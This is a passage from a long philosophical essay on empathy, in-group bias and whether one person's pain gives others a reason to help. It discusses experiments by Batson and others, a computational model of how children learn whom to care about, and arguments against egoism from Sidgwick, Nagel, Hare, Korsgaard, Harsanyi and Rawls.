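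Similarity of appearance can't fully explain whose pain people respond to. In 2010 Alessio Avenanti and colleagues showed black and white people in Italy a needle entering somebody's hand, and measured the response in the nerves controlling the viewer's own hand. Viewers responded to hands of their own race and to a violet hand, but not to hands of the other race. A violet hand looks stranger than either, so what people have learned about a group probably matters too. Xiangyu Zuo and Han found in 2013 that Chinese people who had long lived in Western countries responded about equally to Asian and white faces in pain. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Racial Bias in Neural Response for Pain Is Modulated by Minimal Group*, sorted Chinese and Western faces into arbitrary groups. The anterior cingulate still responded more to Chinese faces, but the grouping changed the bias.

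A weaker brain response to outsiders' pain matters more if people also help outsiders less. In *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences* (2010), Hein, Silani and colleagues had 16 male football fans watch a fellow fan and a fan of a rival team receive painful shocks. Each participant could then help by taking some of the pain himself. Men whose anterior insula responded more strongly to a fellow fan's pain were more willing to share it. With rivals, the best predictor was activity in the nucleus accumbens, an area that responds to rewards, and men with more activity there helped less. *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* links activity in this area to pleasure at other people's misfortunes, which fits Byrnes's suggestion that an enemy's pain can be rewarding. Sixteen men are too few to settle how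 large the effect is, and because football fans choose their rivals, the result may not apply to outsiders in general.

More empathy might not help outsiders if most of it goes to one's own group. In 2017 Emile Bruneau and colleagues asked Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about Muslim refugees, and Greeks about Germans. People who felt more empathy for the other group were more willing to help it and less willing to see it harmed. The reverse was true of people who felt more empathy for their own group.

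### Sheri's place in the queue

Empathy can also make people unfair when no rival group is involved. In 1995 Batson and three colleagues played 60 students an interview with Sheri Summers, an invented ten-year-old with a fatal illness. She was waiting for a drug that would make the rest of her life more comfortable. The researchers asked half the students to imagine how Sheri felt and the other half to stay objective. Every student could then move her into a group of children who would get the drug immediately. This would delay the drug for children who were ahead of her because they needed it more or had waited longer.

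Among the students who had tried to stay objective, 33 per cent moved Sheri up, compared with 73 per cent of those who had imagined her feelings.

In a companion experiment, participants assigned two other people to tasks, one of which could earn raffle tickets while the other could bring electric shocks. Participants who felt sympathy for one person after reading about her troubles more often gave her the pleasant task instead of choosing at random. They agreed with the other participants that this was less fair and less moral than choosing at random. Batson's group concluded that concern for a person and a commitment to justice are separate motives that sometimes conflict.

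### Bloom's case against empathy

Paul Bloom, who worked on the experiment with the hill and the helpful shapes, used findings like these to argue his case in *Against Empathy* (2016). He compares empathy to a spotlight because it focuses on one person and leaves out everyone else, and we tend to direct it at people who are nearby, attractive or like us. It also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering, since nobody can feel the pain of a thousand people a thousand times as strongly as the pain of one. Zaki's *Empathy Is a Moral Force* recounts one of Bloom's examples, in which television viewers sent hundreds of thousands of dollars to Baby Jessica, a toddler who fell down a well, while many other people suffered unnoticed. Bloom would rather we relied on compassion guided by reasoning about what does the most good.

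Bloom mainly uses "empathy" to mean affective empathy, but the waiting-list experiment doesn't show that compassion would be any fairer. In his National Humanities Center essay, Batson counts compassion and tenderness as forms of empathic concern, the feeling his instructions were meant to produce. The students who moved Sheri up the list therefore apparently felt the compassion Bloom recommends. If Bloom's proposal would make people fairer, it must be because of the reasoning it calls for.

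Zaki replies that these limits aren't fixed, because people often choose whether to empathise. They avoid it when it would be expensive or painful, and make more effort when they are lonely or think their friends value it. Zaki and his colleagues found that people who believed empathy could grow were more willing to empathise, especially with members of other groups. Zaki adds that acting from feeling has benefits that acting from principle may lack. For example, older volunteers tended to live longer, but only if they volunteered for other people's sake.

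Zaki's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks empathy is hopelessly biased. It is less effective against Bloom, because Zaki accepts that principles are a better guide for policy and wants people to adjust their empathy to fit them. People would still need a source for those principles.

### Correcting for distance

Hume saw a similar problem for his own theory. If we approve of people's characters because we sympathise with those they benefit, we should think more highly of a kind neighbour than of an equally kind person in China, but we call them equally virtuous. He answers in Book 3 of the *Treatise* that we learn to judge from "steady and general points of view". We set aside our own position and consider how someone's character affects the people around them.

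Hume compares this to correcting for distance when we look at things. A beautiful face gives us less pleasure from twenty paces away, but we don't say it has become less beautiful, because we know how it would look up close. We also have a practical reason to make the correction. If everybody judged from where they stood, people would constantly contradict one another, and would contradict themselves whenever they moved.

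Hume's correction changes what we say more reliably than what we feel. He admits that a master may feel more affection for a loyal servant than for Marcus Brutus without saying that the servant deserves more praise. The correction also applies to judgements of character, so a man who is good to his family and friends may be judged favourably even if he never thinks about foreigners. Hume therefore gives a better explanation of how people in different places can agree about someone's merits than of why they would care about strangers.

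Adam Smith came closer to that question in Part III of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, where he imagined that an earthquake had swallowed all of China. A humane European would express his sorrow, reflect on how uncertain life is, and go back to his business. If he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, he wouldn't sleep tonight. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of letting a hundred million people die to save the finger.

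The European feels more about his own finger than about the distant strangers, so Smith thinks something other than fellow feeling must hold him back from sacrificing them to save it. He proposes that we learn to look at ourselves as an impartial spectator would. We first judge other people, then discover that they judge us and start to see our own conduct through their eyes. Because real onlookers may be biased or badly informed, we eventually imagine one who is neither. To this spectator, the European is no more important than anyone else.

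But refusing to kill a hundred million people is a low standard, and the man could meet it without sending any help to China. Smith thought it right that people should look after themselves, their families and their own countries first, and he did not think the spectator would ask them to care equally about everyone. The impartial observer in the economist John Harsanyi's later argument, by contrast, counts everyone's welfare equally.

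### Mengzi's ox

The Chinese philosopher Mengzi (late fourth century BCE) began with concern for people close to us. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, sets out Mengzi's argument and compares it with the golden rule. Mengzi says that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, though he doesn't claim that everyone would save the child. They would not feel this to win the parents' favour, to impress the neighbours, or because they disliked the sound of the child's cries. Batson's experiments later tested similar explanations. Mengzi calls the feeling a "sprout" from which benevolence can grow.

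King Xuan of Qi had plundered a neighbouring state and killed people who welcomed his army with food. He had also once seen a frightened ox on its way to sacrifice and ordered his servants to use a sheep instead. Mengzi told him that if he could be moved by an ox, he could care for his people. Mengzi advised him to treat the old and young of his own family as they deserve, and then extend this to the old and young of other families.

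Schwitzgebel sets out the two kinds of thinking in steps:

| Golden rule | Mengzi's extension |
|---|---|
| If I were in her situation, I would want to be treated in a certain way. | I care about someone close to me and want something for her. |
| I should treat others as I would want them to treat me. | This other person is more distant, but similar in the ways that matter. |
| So I will treat her in that way. | So I want the same thing for this other person. |

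Ben already wants his sister not to burn herself. To extend this concern to a girl abroad, he only needs to see that she is like his sister in the relevant ways. He doesn't have to imagine being her. Schwitzgebel thinks this is easier for a child than working out what he would want if he had someone else's desires and beliefs, which Hoffman thinks children become able to do at about six to nine years old. Ben may also judge what another little girl would enjoy better by thinking of his sister than by thinking of himself. People who neglect themselves can use the method in reverse. A man who never takes a holiday but would want his father to have one can conclude that he deserves one too, whereas the golden rule might lead him to deny his father a holiday.

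Schwitzgebel and his colleagues have a little evidence that extension persuades people. They showed each online participant one of 90 arguments for giving to charity, then let them donate from a surprise $10 bonus. Participants who read one of the six arguments that used something like Mengzi's extension donated $3.86 on average, compared with $3.38 for the rest. Those who read one of the eight arguments that used perspective-taking or a similar thought experiment donated $3.29, compared with $3.43 for the rest. However, a coder identified the six extension arguments only after the experiment, and those arguments may have been better written or differed in other ways.

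One successful argument is that most of us would pay $25,000 or more to save our own child's sight, while $25 can prevent a child in a poor country from going blind. The argument works if the reader accepts that this child matters more than a thousandth as much as her own.

Mengzi's method depends on deciding which similarities matter. The king could say that he had seen the ox but had never seen most of his subjects. He could also become consistent by hardening himself to the ox, a possibility Schwitzgebel credits to the philosopher Bryan Van Norden. Mengzi advised gentlemen to stay away from the kitchen so that the suffering of animals killed for meat would not influence them too much. He evidently didn't want people to extend every sympathetic feeling.

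### Learning how much each person counts

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, propose a way for children to learn how far to extend their concern. They assume that people are born ready to give some weight to others' welfare, and ask how a child learns how much weight to give to whom. In their model, the utility of an outcome for person i is

U_i = (1 − γ_i)R_i + γ_i Σ_j α_ij R_j

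Here R_i is i's own welfare, R_j is the welfare of another person j, and the sum covers everyone else. Welfare can include more than pleasure and pain. The number γ_i, between 0 and 1, is how much i cares about others in general, and α_ij is the weight i gives to j in particular. If γ_i is 0, i is completely selfish.

A child can't learn a separate weight for every person alive, so the model calculates these weights from relationships:

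α_ij = φ_ij + Σ_p w_p f_p(i, j)

For each relationship p, f_p is 1 if i and j have that relationship and 0 if they don't, and w_p is how much the relationship matters to i. Two people may be relatives, belong to the same group, exchange favours, or be part of the same wider community of cooperators, and a fifth relationship holds between any two people. The term φ_ij represents personal feelings, such as love or hatred, that the relationships don't explain. The weight i gives to herself is 1 − γ_i, and this weight and the relationship weights add up to 1.

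Suppose Ben's mother can give up 2 units of her own welfare to bring someone else 10, and her γ is 0.5. Helping then has a utility of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × α × 10, or 5α − 1, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. Ben considers whether his mother has narrow values, with weights of 0.25 for relatives, 0.15 for her group and 0.10 for everyone, or wide values, with weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40. Her sister falls into all three categories, so the three weights add up to an α of 0.50 either way. In the model, people don't always choose the option with the higher utility, and in a simple version the chance of helping is 1 / (1 + e^(−(5α − 1))).

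| Who needs help | α if values are narrow | Chance of helping | α if values are wide | Chance of helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister | 0.50 | 82% | 0.50 | 82% |
| A neighbour | 0.25 | 56% | 0.45 | 78% |
| A foreigner | 0.10 | 38% | 0.40 | 73% |

Ben learns nothing about which values his mother has when she helps her sister, because she would be equally likely to do that under either possibility. He learns more if she helps a foreigner. If he first thought the two possibilities equally likely, his probability for wide values rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.38), or about 0.66, by Bayes' rule. A second such act raises it to 0.79 and a third to 0.88. He can then predict how she would treat someone neither of them has met.

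In the full model, Ben also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar values, so he can infer something about the others from what he learns about one neighbour. This assumption makes the model hierarchical. In a simulated society of 20 people, a learner who mostly watched her family and her own group soon inferred their values but remained unsure about the values of outsiders.

### From his mother's values to his own

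Ben could know his mother's values without sharing them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that one reason he might change his own is that he wants them to match those of the people he cares about, which they call external alignment. At first he may be attached only to his mother and copy her. If she cares about the neighbours, he begins to care about them too, and so to copy some of their values. A child who admires an unusually impartial person can become more impartial in the same way. But copying can't explain how a society comes to value people nobody in it valued before.

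They propose that this happens through internal alignment, in which Ben adjusts his general values to fit his feelings about particular people. Suppose he has adopted the narrow values above and then makes friends with a foreign boy, which adds a φ of 0.3. He now gives his friend a weight of 0.40, but his general values imply only 0.10. He looks for new general values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the weights he gives people and the weights those values imply, across everyone he considers.

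If Ben considers his sister (0.50), his neighbour Anna (0.25), his foreign friend (0.40) and one foreign child he has never met (0.10), the best fit is 0.25 for relatives, 0 for the group and 0.25 for everyone. The weight he gives the child he has never met therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.25. If helping her requires the same sacrifice and brings the same benefit as before, the utility of helping her rises from −0.5 to 0.25. Had he considered nine such children instead of one, this first adjustment would have raised their weight only to 0.13. One friendship may therefore do little to increase Ben's concern for other foreigners if he thinks of his friend as one foreigner among many.

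Some evidence suggests that feelings for one person do spread like this. *Empathy and Attitudes* (Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues, 1997) reports three experiments in which people who felt empathy for a young woman with AIDS or a homeless man came to have more positive attitudes towards people with AIDS or homeless people. Empathy for a convicted murderer had a similar effect on attitudes towards murderers, though it appeared only some weeks later. So the same feeling that led people to favour Sheri unfairly can also widen their concern, if they see the person as one of a group.

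Concern for one person doesn't always spread to others in the same group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a homophobic father who learns that his child is gay. He may come to value gay people more, but he may also make an exception for his child or love the child less. And if Ben came to hate one foreign child, the same process could lower the weight he gives to all foreign children.

In simulations that began with a society of narrow values, some people in each generation formed an attachment to a randomly chosen person. When 5 per cent of them did so, values hardly changed. When 25 per cent did, impartial values predominated after three generations. But when people mostly became attached to those they already met often, impartial values took about ten generations to overtake narrow ones, even at 25 per cent. Without internal alignment, values changed little or not at all. A society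 that began with impartial values stayed impartial even when its members formed new attachments within their own groups, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call a "moral ratchet". However, those attachments were all positive, and in another simulation hatred narrowed an impartial person's values.

The simulations show what would happen if people learned this way. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) later applied a related model to people's moral judgements, with the aim of designing autonomous vehicles. That tests whether the model can learn from real judgements, but not whether children learn their values by the same steps. The learner in the model also has the category of "all people" from the start, so the model can explain how a child might come to give that category more weight, but not how the child forms it.

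### Children who would save the dogs

In 2018 Karri Neldner and colleagues asked 151 children aged four to ten to place 24 pictures of people, animals and parts of the natural environment on a circle with three levels of concern. Younger and older children showed about the same amount of concern overall. If concern began with the family and steadily widened, older children would be expected to care about more kinds of beings. Instead, they used the outer levels more, making finer distinctions than simply including or excluding things. With age, children also gave more concern to human beings than to other forms of life, and more to vulnerable people such as the sick.

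In 2021, Matti Wilks, Bloom and colleagues asked children aged five to nine, and adults, whether to save people or animals when they could not save both. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a person's, and they often chose to save several dogs rather than one person. They valued pigs less, but most would still save ten pigs rather than one person. Almost all the adults would save one person rather than a hundred dogs or pigs.

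Moral concern is therefore unlikely to widen steadily as people grow up. Concern for human strangers may grow while concern for animals shrinks in comparison, probably because children learn from adults how much animals are supposed to count. But the children were answering questions about imaginary rescues, and a child who says he would save ten pigs may still eat bacon, perhaps because he doesn't know where it comes from or hasn't connected the two. Where a child places pictures on a circle is also weak evidence of what that child would give up for a stranger.

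### Singer's escalator

Peter Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that evolution left human beings inclined to help their relatives, people who return favours, and members of their own group, and that reasoning does most to extend this concern further. People who live together, he says, have to justify what they do. If Ben takes the last biscuit, "because it's good for me" won't satisfy Anna, who could say the same. He needs a reason that she could accept too, so he has to treat his own interests as no more important than hers. Once he has accepted this within his group, he can ask why the group's interests should matter more than those of outsiders. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it can take people further than they meant to go.

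In Singer's best-known example, you pass a child drowning in a shallow pond and can save her, but doing so will ruin your expensive shoes. If you ought to save her, he argues, you also ought to give a similar sum to save a child far away, because distance makes no moral difference. Schwitzgebel points out that this argument has the same form as Mengzi's extension, since it begins with a child whom the reader already wants to save.

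People practised at moral reasoning don't seem to live by it more than others do. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethics professors behave much like other professors on a wide range of measures. Feeling seems to matter for some very generous people. In 2014 Abigail Marsh and colleagues studied 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, and found that their right amygdala, which is involved in recognising fear, responded more to frightened faces than other people's did. This difference doesn't show that feeling made them donate, and they may also have reasoned carefully.

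Children's choices about dogs and pigs raise another difficulty. Singer thinks that any creature's suffering should count, whatever its species, and five-year-olds seem closer to this view than adults do, though adults are better at reasoning. He can reply that adults have learned a custom of discounting animals and have not yet thought it through. That may be true, but it would mean that people also learn to ignore certain arguments as they grow up.

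Singer's claim is more plausible if reasoning works on concern that people already have. In the simulations, attachments to outsiders changed a society's values only if its members also tried to make their values consistent. Without those attachments, they would have had nothing to revise. Likewise, a reader who did not care about the child in the pond could accept that distance is irrelevant and conclude that neither that child nor a distant one was worth losing a pair of shoes to save.

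## Whether the badness of my pain gives me a reason to relieve yours

The reader who would let both children drown to save his shoes is heartless, but he may not have made a mistake. Philosophers have long tried to show that he has. Many of them argue that because he already accepts that his own pain is bad, he is committed to caring about other people's pain.

Suppose Ben grows up to be an egoist, someone who thinks each person has reason to promote only his own good. He still has the concept of what is good for Anna. When she burns her hand, he agrees that the burn is bad for her and that she has a reason to hold her hand under the tap. But he thinks he has no reason to help her unless helping would also benefit him. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, and Ben could have one without feeling any wish to act on it. Showing that most people would help Anna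 is therefore not enough to refute him.

### Sidgwick's point of view of the universe

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, compares the good of everyone to the good of one person over a lifetime. It is unreasonable to prefer a smaller pleasure today to a greater one next year merely because today comes first. Sidgwick thinks we form the idea of universal good in much the same way, by putting together the goods of different individuals instead of different moments. His argument goes roughly as follows:

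1. Universal good is made up of the goods of all individuals.
2. From the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's, unless more good is likely to come of it.
3. A rational being ought to aim at good generally, and not only at one part of it.
4. So each of us ought to regard anyone else's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller, or harder to know or to bring about.

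Sidgwick finds this as self-evident as an axiom of arithmetic. He thinks it requires less in practice than it seems to, because people usually do the most good by looking after those close to them.

Ben can reject step 3 by agreeing that nobody's happiness matters more from the point of view of the universe, but denying that he has to take that point of view. Sidgwick admits that he cannot refute an egoist who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, and can only point out that helping others often makes the egoist happier too. The argument works against Ben only if he claims more, for instance that nature designed him to seek his own happiness and that his happiness is therefore good from the universe's point of view. He would then have to say the same of Anna's happiness. Moore denied that an egoist could make only the narrower claim, because he thought "my own good" had no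 separate meaning.

Sidgwick points out that if Ben asks why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's, he can also ask why he should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. If Hume was right that a self is only a series of feelings, it isn't obvious why one part of the series should care about another part any more than about a different series. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks egoism needs no defence, but Ben could respond by caring only about the present, and that wouldn't help Anna.

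Sidgwick partly agreed with the egoist. In his last chapter, he calls the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental", and says he thinks it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end. He also found benevolence self-evident, so he had two principles that could conflict. Philosophers call this the dualism of practical reason.

### Nagel's burn patients

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *The limits of objectivity*, imagines several people in hospital with severe burns. One of them understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour a reason to take one. But he asks how the neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel calls the question "crazy". With help from what he adds in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), his argument can be set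 out like this:

1. My pain gives me a reason to want it to stop.
2. When I notice how bad it is, the thought that it is mine plays no part.
3. So its badness does not depend on whose pain it is.
4. So anyone has a reason to want it to stop, whoever is in pain.

Nagel is probably right about step 2. Someone with a burnt hand minds the pain without first checking whose hand it is. But Ben can deny that step 3 follows. When people see rain through the window, they think "it's raining" and not "it's raining here", because they don't need to mention the place. They would be wrong to conclude that it is raining everywhere. Similarly, the thought "mine" may be missing from Ben's experience of pain only because he never feels anybody else's.

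Carlson (1990) makes a related objection in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*. He argues that even if everyone's pain is equally awful, this doesn't show that its awfulness gives everyone a reason to relieve it. Nagel would still have to show that the awfulness is "agent-neutral", meaning that it counts for every agent, not just the sufferer.

Nagel also points out how strange it would be to accept the egoist's view of one's own pain. If Ben were burnt, he would have to say that he has every reason to want a painkiller, but that the nurse, apart from her wages and her own interests, has no reason to give him one. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, states the same consequence more bluntly, saying that for an egoist, the fact that I would suffer is not in itself a reason for you not to torture me. Rachels still calls egoism "wickedly hard to refute". I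 think Nagel shows that few people believe egoism when they are the ones in pain. Ben could admit that he doesn't believe it at such moments, but attribute his disbelief to the pain.

### Hare's exchange of places

The English philosopher R. M. Hare tried to get a preference out of knowledge. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argues that Ben can't fully know how much Anna wants her pain to stop unless he comes to want something himself. He must want it to stop, just as strongly, in the imaginary case where he is in her place and has her preferences. Hare combines this with a claim about the word "ought":

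1. To know fully what the burn is like for Anna, Ben must imagine being in her place with her preferences.
2. If he does, he now wants the pain to stop in that imaginary case as strongly as she wants it to stop in reality.
3. If he says he ought to leave her to it, he must prescribe the same for every exactly similar case, including the one where the burn is his.
4. So he must weigh his new preference against his wish to stay on the sofa, and he can sincerely accept only the judgement that the stronger one supports.

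In Hare's example, you want to park your car where somebody has left a bicycle. The owner would rather you didn't move it, but he doesn't mind much. Once you have imagined his position, the conflict is between two preferences of your own, and the stronger is for moving the bicycle. If you do the same with everybody an action affects, you will choose what satisfies their preferences most overall, and Hare concludes that this leads to utilitarianism.

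Step 2 is doubtful even when the other person is one's own future self. Ben may know exactly how badly he will want to drive home after six drinks and still want his friends to hide the keys. Hare's claim is more convincing about pain, since it is hard to picture a burn vividly without caring whether it would stop if it were yours. But the psychopathic offenders described earlier seemed to know what hurts people without minding much. If Hare replies that they can't *fully* know, he risks making the claim true by definition.

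Ben can avoid the conclusion more easily by refusing to make moral judgements at all, in which case step 3 doesn't apply to him. Hare accepted that such an amoralist is consistent, but argued that most people would be unwise to live that way. Like Sidgwick, he ended by telling egoists that acting morally is usually in their own interest.

### Korsgaard's shared reasons

Nagel and his critics both assume that a reason starts as somebody's own and ask whether it also counts for others. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard rejects this starting point. She argues that values are neither subjective nor objective but "intersubjective", and that they arise from relations between people. Her fullest argument is in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), where she imagines a victim asking his tormentor how he would like it if someone did that to him. Applied to Ben, it comes to this:

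1. If Anna twisted Ben's arm, he would think that she had a reason to stop, and not merely wish that she would.
2. He would think so because he is a person, not because he is Ben.
3. Anna is a person too.
4. So he must accept that her pain gives him a reason to stop hurting her.

Korsgaard supports this by comparing reasons with words. Wittgenstein argued that no word could have a meaning that only one person could ever understand, and she thinks reasons can't be private either. When Anna says "Stop, you're hurting me", Ben can't hear her words as mere noise. Korsgaard thinks that by understanding them he has already begun to treat what she says as a reason.

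A consistent egoist would reject step 1. Ben would want Anna to let go of his arm, but he would not think she had any reason to unless he threatened her. He can also say that understanding a reason is different from sharing it. A chess player can see why her opponent has a reason to take her queen without having any reason to help him do it.

Few people could keep up the egoist's attitude while someone was twisting their arm, so Korsgaard's argument is hard to resist in the situation she describes. It is less compelling when applied to strangers. The child in a distant country isn't speaking to Ben, and he hasn't hurt her. If reasons arise from relations between people, Korsgaard has to explain what relation he has to a child he will never meet. She could reply that they could meet, and that he would then owe the child an answer, but that possibility is a rather weak connection between them.

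### What introspection shows about pleasure

Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, begins with what pleasure is like instead of with reasons. Hedonism, in his sense, is the view that pleasure is the only good thing. The part of his argument that goes from oneself to others has four steps:

1. Looking inward is a reliable way of finding out what our experiences are like.
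2. When Ben looks inward at his pleasure, he finds that it is good, just as he finds that his experiences of sound have volume.
3. If Anna has experiences of the same kind, they have the same features.
4. So her pleasure is good too.

To reach hedonism, Sinhababu adds that no other way of forming moral beliefs is independently reliable. He measures a process's reliability by the share of the beliefs it produces that are true. People have disagreed throughout history even about whether genocide is permissible, so whatever produces most moral beliefs must have produced many false ones. He compares trusting introspection about value to Galileo's trusting his telescope when he turned it on Jupiter, after it had proved reliable for looking at things on earth.

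Ben will object to step 2. He agrees that pleasure feels good, but says he has discovered only that it is good *for him*. An experience of sound has its volume no matter who has the experience, whereas being good for Ben is a relation to Ben. Ben has only inspected his own pleasures, so he can't tell by introspection alone whether the goodness of pleasure is more like volume or like that relation.

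The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects to a different version of the argument, which treats value as something over and above pleasure. If value is something further, direct acquaintance with a feeling would not reveal it. Sinhababu avoids this objection by holding that goodness *is* pleasure. But Ben can then agree that Anna's pleasure is good in that sense and still ask why he should do anything about it.

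In *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, Sinhababu answers that morality is fundamentally about how to feel, and only indirectly about how to act. On his view, good events are those that should please every possible being with moral feelings. He thinks a feeling is as it should be when it is accurate, and that a pleasant feeling such as hope is accurate when it resembles its object, as a picture does. Since hope is pleasant, it is accurate when its object is pleasure, including Anna's.

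I don't find this persuasive. A map of a lake would not be more accurate if it were wet, and it isn't clear why the pleasantness of hope, rather than some other feature of it, has to match what it represents. Even if Sinhababu is right, Ben might accurately hope that Anna feels better and still do nothing to help her.

### Harsanyi's impartial observer

The economist John Harsanyi asked how someone would choose between two outcomes if he had an equal chance of being anyone affected. In articles of 1953 and 1955, he argued that a moral judgement is a choice of this kind. Unlike Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who looks on from outside, Harsanyi's observer expects to become one of the people involved, with that person's tastes as well as position. The argument is short:

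1. The morally better outcome is the one a rational person would choose if he had an equal chance of being each person affected.
2. A rational person facing a risk chooses the option with the highest expected utility.
3. It is possible to measure different people's utilities on one scale.
4. So the morally better outcome is the one with the higher average utility.

If there are n people, the observer has a chance of 1/n of being each of them, so the value he gives to outcome x is

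W(x) = (1/n) × [U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + Uₙ(x)]

where U₁(x) is the utility of x to the first person, and so on. Suppose Ben and Anna are both burnt and there is only one painkiller.

| Who gets the painkiller | Ben's utility | Anna's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Anna | 2 | 8 | 5 |

The observer gives it to Ben, who gains 7 from it, where Anna would gain 4.

Economists can measure one person's utility by the gambles he accepts. If Ben is indifferent between a certain outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst outcome, the certain one lies halfway between them on his scale. But the scale's unit is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Anna's numbers would describe her choices equally well if they were all multiplied by 3. Her utilities would then be 12 without the painkiller and 24 with it, and the averages would be 10.5 if Ben got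 it and 13 if she did. The observer would now give it to Anna, although nothing about either of them has changed.

Harsanyi therefore needs to know whether a painkiller makes more difference to Anna than to Ben, but not which of them is better off to begin with, because adding 100 to all of Anna's numbers would raise both averages by the same amount.

He bases these comparisons on an assumption he thinks reasonable, that other people react to things much as we do once we allow for differences in taste, upbringing and so on. To compare what he would get from a new car with what a friend would get from a sailing boat, he would ask how much he would enjoy the boat if he had his friend's skill and love of sailing. This is Mill's argument from analogy with the corrections that simulation theory requires, and it has the same weaknesses. If Anna felt every pleasure and pain twice as strongly as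 Ben, they might still accept the same gambles, and he would need another way to detect the difference. Still, anyone who gives the last painkiller to the person in more pain makes this kind of comparison, and it would be odd to think that all such decisions are arbitrary.

Amartya Sen objected that utilities measured from people's choices between gambles may not be amounts of welfare. A cautious person might prefer a life with a welfare of 4 to an even chance of 10 or 0, though the average of 10 and 0 is 5. Harsanyi could adjust the utilities to reflect this caution, but the observer would then maximise average utility without necessarily maximising average welfare.

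Ben can accept everything Harsanyi proves about moral preferences and still act on his personal ones, because he knows that he is not Anna. The argument is more useful to somebody who already wants to be impartial but doesn't know how to weigh one person against another.

### The separateness of persons

People who want to be impartial may still object to Harsanyi's method. Ben had good reason to swallow his foul-tasting syrup, because he was the one who would recover. Suppose instead that Anna could swallow the syrup and Ben would recover. The sum of pleasure and pain is the same, but Anna has the foul taste and gets no benefit. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism extends to a whole society a way of choosing that makes sense for one person, and so "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Nozick argued that when one person is sacrificed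 for another's benefit, there is no larger being who gains overall.

The objection is stronger when the stakes are higher. Sinhababu imagines a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander in front of it. If you didn't know which of the six you were, your chance of dying would be five in six without the push and one in six with it. Sinhababu concludes that all six should hope for the push. But the push kills the bystander, and the good odds he would have had behind a veil of ignorance don't compensate him for that.

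Sidgwick also called the distinction between individuals fundamental, but he was explaining why he could not refute egoism. Rawls, who was not an egoist, wanted to protect people from having to make large sacrifices so that others could gain more. He thought that people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their own place in it would consider first how the worst-off would fare. One can therefore care about everybody without thinking that their pains add up. Korsgaard holds that my happiness is good for me and yours is good for you, but the sum is not good for anyone.

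Harsanyi replied in 1975 that attending only to the worst-off has terrible results. Suppose two people have pneumonia and there is one dose of antibiotic. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Rawls's rule would seem to favour the cancer patient, who is worse off, yet most of us would give the drug to the other. Rawls could answer that he designed the rule for the institutions of a society, not for hospital wards. The example shows that the size of a benefit matters, but not that it is all that matters. A person could give extra weight to the worse-off without giving them absolute priority.

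Derek Parfit challenged the assumption behind this objection. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that one person's life over time consists of connected experiences, with no further fact, such as a soul, to unify them. The boundary between two lives is then less deep than it seems, and compensating Anna later differs less deeply from compensating Ben. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2025), Roger Crisp points out that this needn't worry an egoist, who can still try to make his own series of experiences go as well as possible. Crisp has become more sympathetic to a more radical, Buddhist view on which there are only moments of consciousness and no lasting self. Egoism would then be in serious difficulty, because there would be no lasting person whose good could be promoted over a lifetime. Anna's complaint that she drank the syrup and Ben got better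 would be in serious difficulty too.

### Whether the origin of concern discredits it

If Millidge is right, people began to care about others because their brains applied values learned from their own pains to cases that brought them no pain. Ben could use this to argue that his childhood concern for Anna was an error that he is now old enough to correct.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024) explain it in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution has done something similar to our values.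 It favoured whatever attitudes helped our ancestors leave descendants, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if those attitudes matched moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks.

Sidgwick had already considered the origins of moral beliefs. Darwin suggested that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, mothers would think it their duty to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick thought that this cast doubt on particular moral rules but not on abstract principles such as benevolence. In the 2012 article whose title Crisp reused, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer develop the idea into an argument against egoism:

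1. A belief loses its justification if its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true.
2. Evolution explains in this way why people favour themselves and their relatives.
3. It does not explain why anyone believes that a stranger's good matters as much as his own, since acting on that belief would not have helped his genes.
4. The general ability to reason, which did help people survive, explains that belief better.
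5. So benevolence keeps its justification and egoism loses it, which resolves Sidgwick's dualism.

Ben can reject step 2 as it applies to him. Crisp notes that evolution would favour people who care about themselves and their families, and that strict egoism is almost as far from this as universal benevolence is. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, objects that benevolence is open to debunking too. Crisp has nevertheless come to doubt egoism. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants waste good things for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no special weight to themselves. The first group seems to him more clearly irrational. If Ben disagrees, he has to explain what is irrational about the second.

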